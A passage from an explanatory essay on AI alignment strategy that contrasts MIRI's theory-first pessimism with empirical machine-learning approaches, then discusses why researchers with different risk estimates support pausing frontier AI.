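MIRI's staff don't all share one view. A commenter who referred to them as colleagues wrote that some are much more optimistic than Soares. Lisa Thiergart dissented from the 2024 strategy, wanting MIRI to do more research, preferably with experiments, that could support safety standards and convince government advisers and AI companies. But the dissent didn't defend theory as a way to solve alignment in time.

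MIRI also kept paying for some of the work it expected to be too late, including Kosoy's. Soares wrote in 2022 that MIRI funds, or offers to fund, almost everyone who does original work that would help with the central problem if it succeeded. This is consistent with MIRI's pessimism, because a small chance of success can be worth a grant. A grant from MIRI therefore doesn't show that it expects the research to succeed in time.

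Many machine-learning researchers think the whole dispute is irrelevant. Soon after GPT-4 came out, one of them argued that alignment is a machine-learning problem and that abstract work on decision theory won't solve it, because nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often from crude tricks that happened to work. The writer wanted researchers to look for methods that might still work on superhuman AI and test them on current models. The writer agreed with MIRI that the field was far off track, with perhaps 300 alignment researchers to 100,000 in machine learning, but considered the problem solvable and put the risk of an existential catastrophe within 20 years at about 5%.

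Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the theory of values for many years, moved in the same direction. He told Soares that philosophy and mathematics had been useful but that their usefulness had ended, perhaps temporarily. He turned to experiments with image classifiers built to request help when their training examples are ambiguous, such as a smiling face with the word "sad" written on it, and expected the experiments to lead to new theory. Soares thought such a tool was worth having but couldn't see how it would give a very capable AI an aim in the first place.

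If these researchers are right, a slow theory programme matters much less, because safety doesn't depend on it. This year's results support their view up to a point, since AI agents have reduced ten measurable failures in small models without any deep theory. Soares wouldn't count that against his own view, because he doesn't expect current models to give much warning of what happens after the sharp left turn. That makes his view hard to test before it is too late. The empirical researchers have a similar problem, because reducing measurable failures in small models doesn't show that their methods will work on a superintelligence.

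Some organisations combine the two approaches. UK AISI includes learning theory in its research agenda because it wants to find out what shapes a model's training and use that knowledge to control the result.

### What more time would buy

Nearly everyone in this dispute would welcome a delay. MIRI said in its April 2024 newsletter that it hoped governments would slow frontier AI for "a very long time". Kosoy supports campaigns for a pause. Dai estimates a chance of about 50% that failed alignment will destroy most of the future's value. That is much lower than the estimates of MIRI's leaders, but Dai considers it more than enough to justify a pause.

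The formula suggests why people with such different estimates can agree on a halt. If a halt moved the median deadline back by 20 years and changed nothing else, the pessimist's chance would rise from 3% to 17% and the optimist's from 29% to 47%. These are similar gains, so the two have almost equally strong reasons to want the halt.

Kosoy would use the time gained from a halt to work on theory, while Yudkowsky and Soares would start with human enhancement to produce smarter researchers, for example by uploading minds to computers. One commenter on MIRI's update objected that uploading isn't feasible in the next few decades and that selecting embryos for intelligence would take decades to generations. Others thought that editing many genes at once could work sooner. If the first commenter is right, a 20-year halt would end before the smarter researchers had started work.
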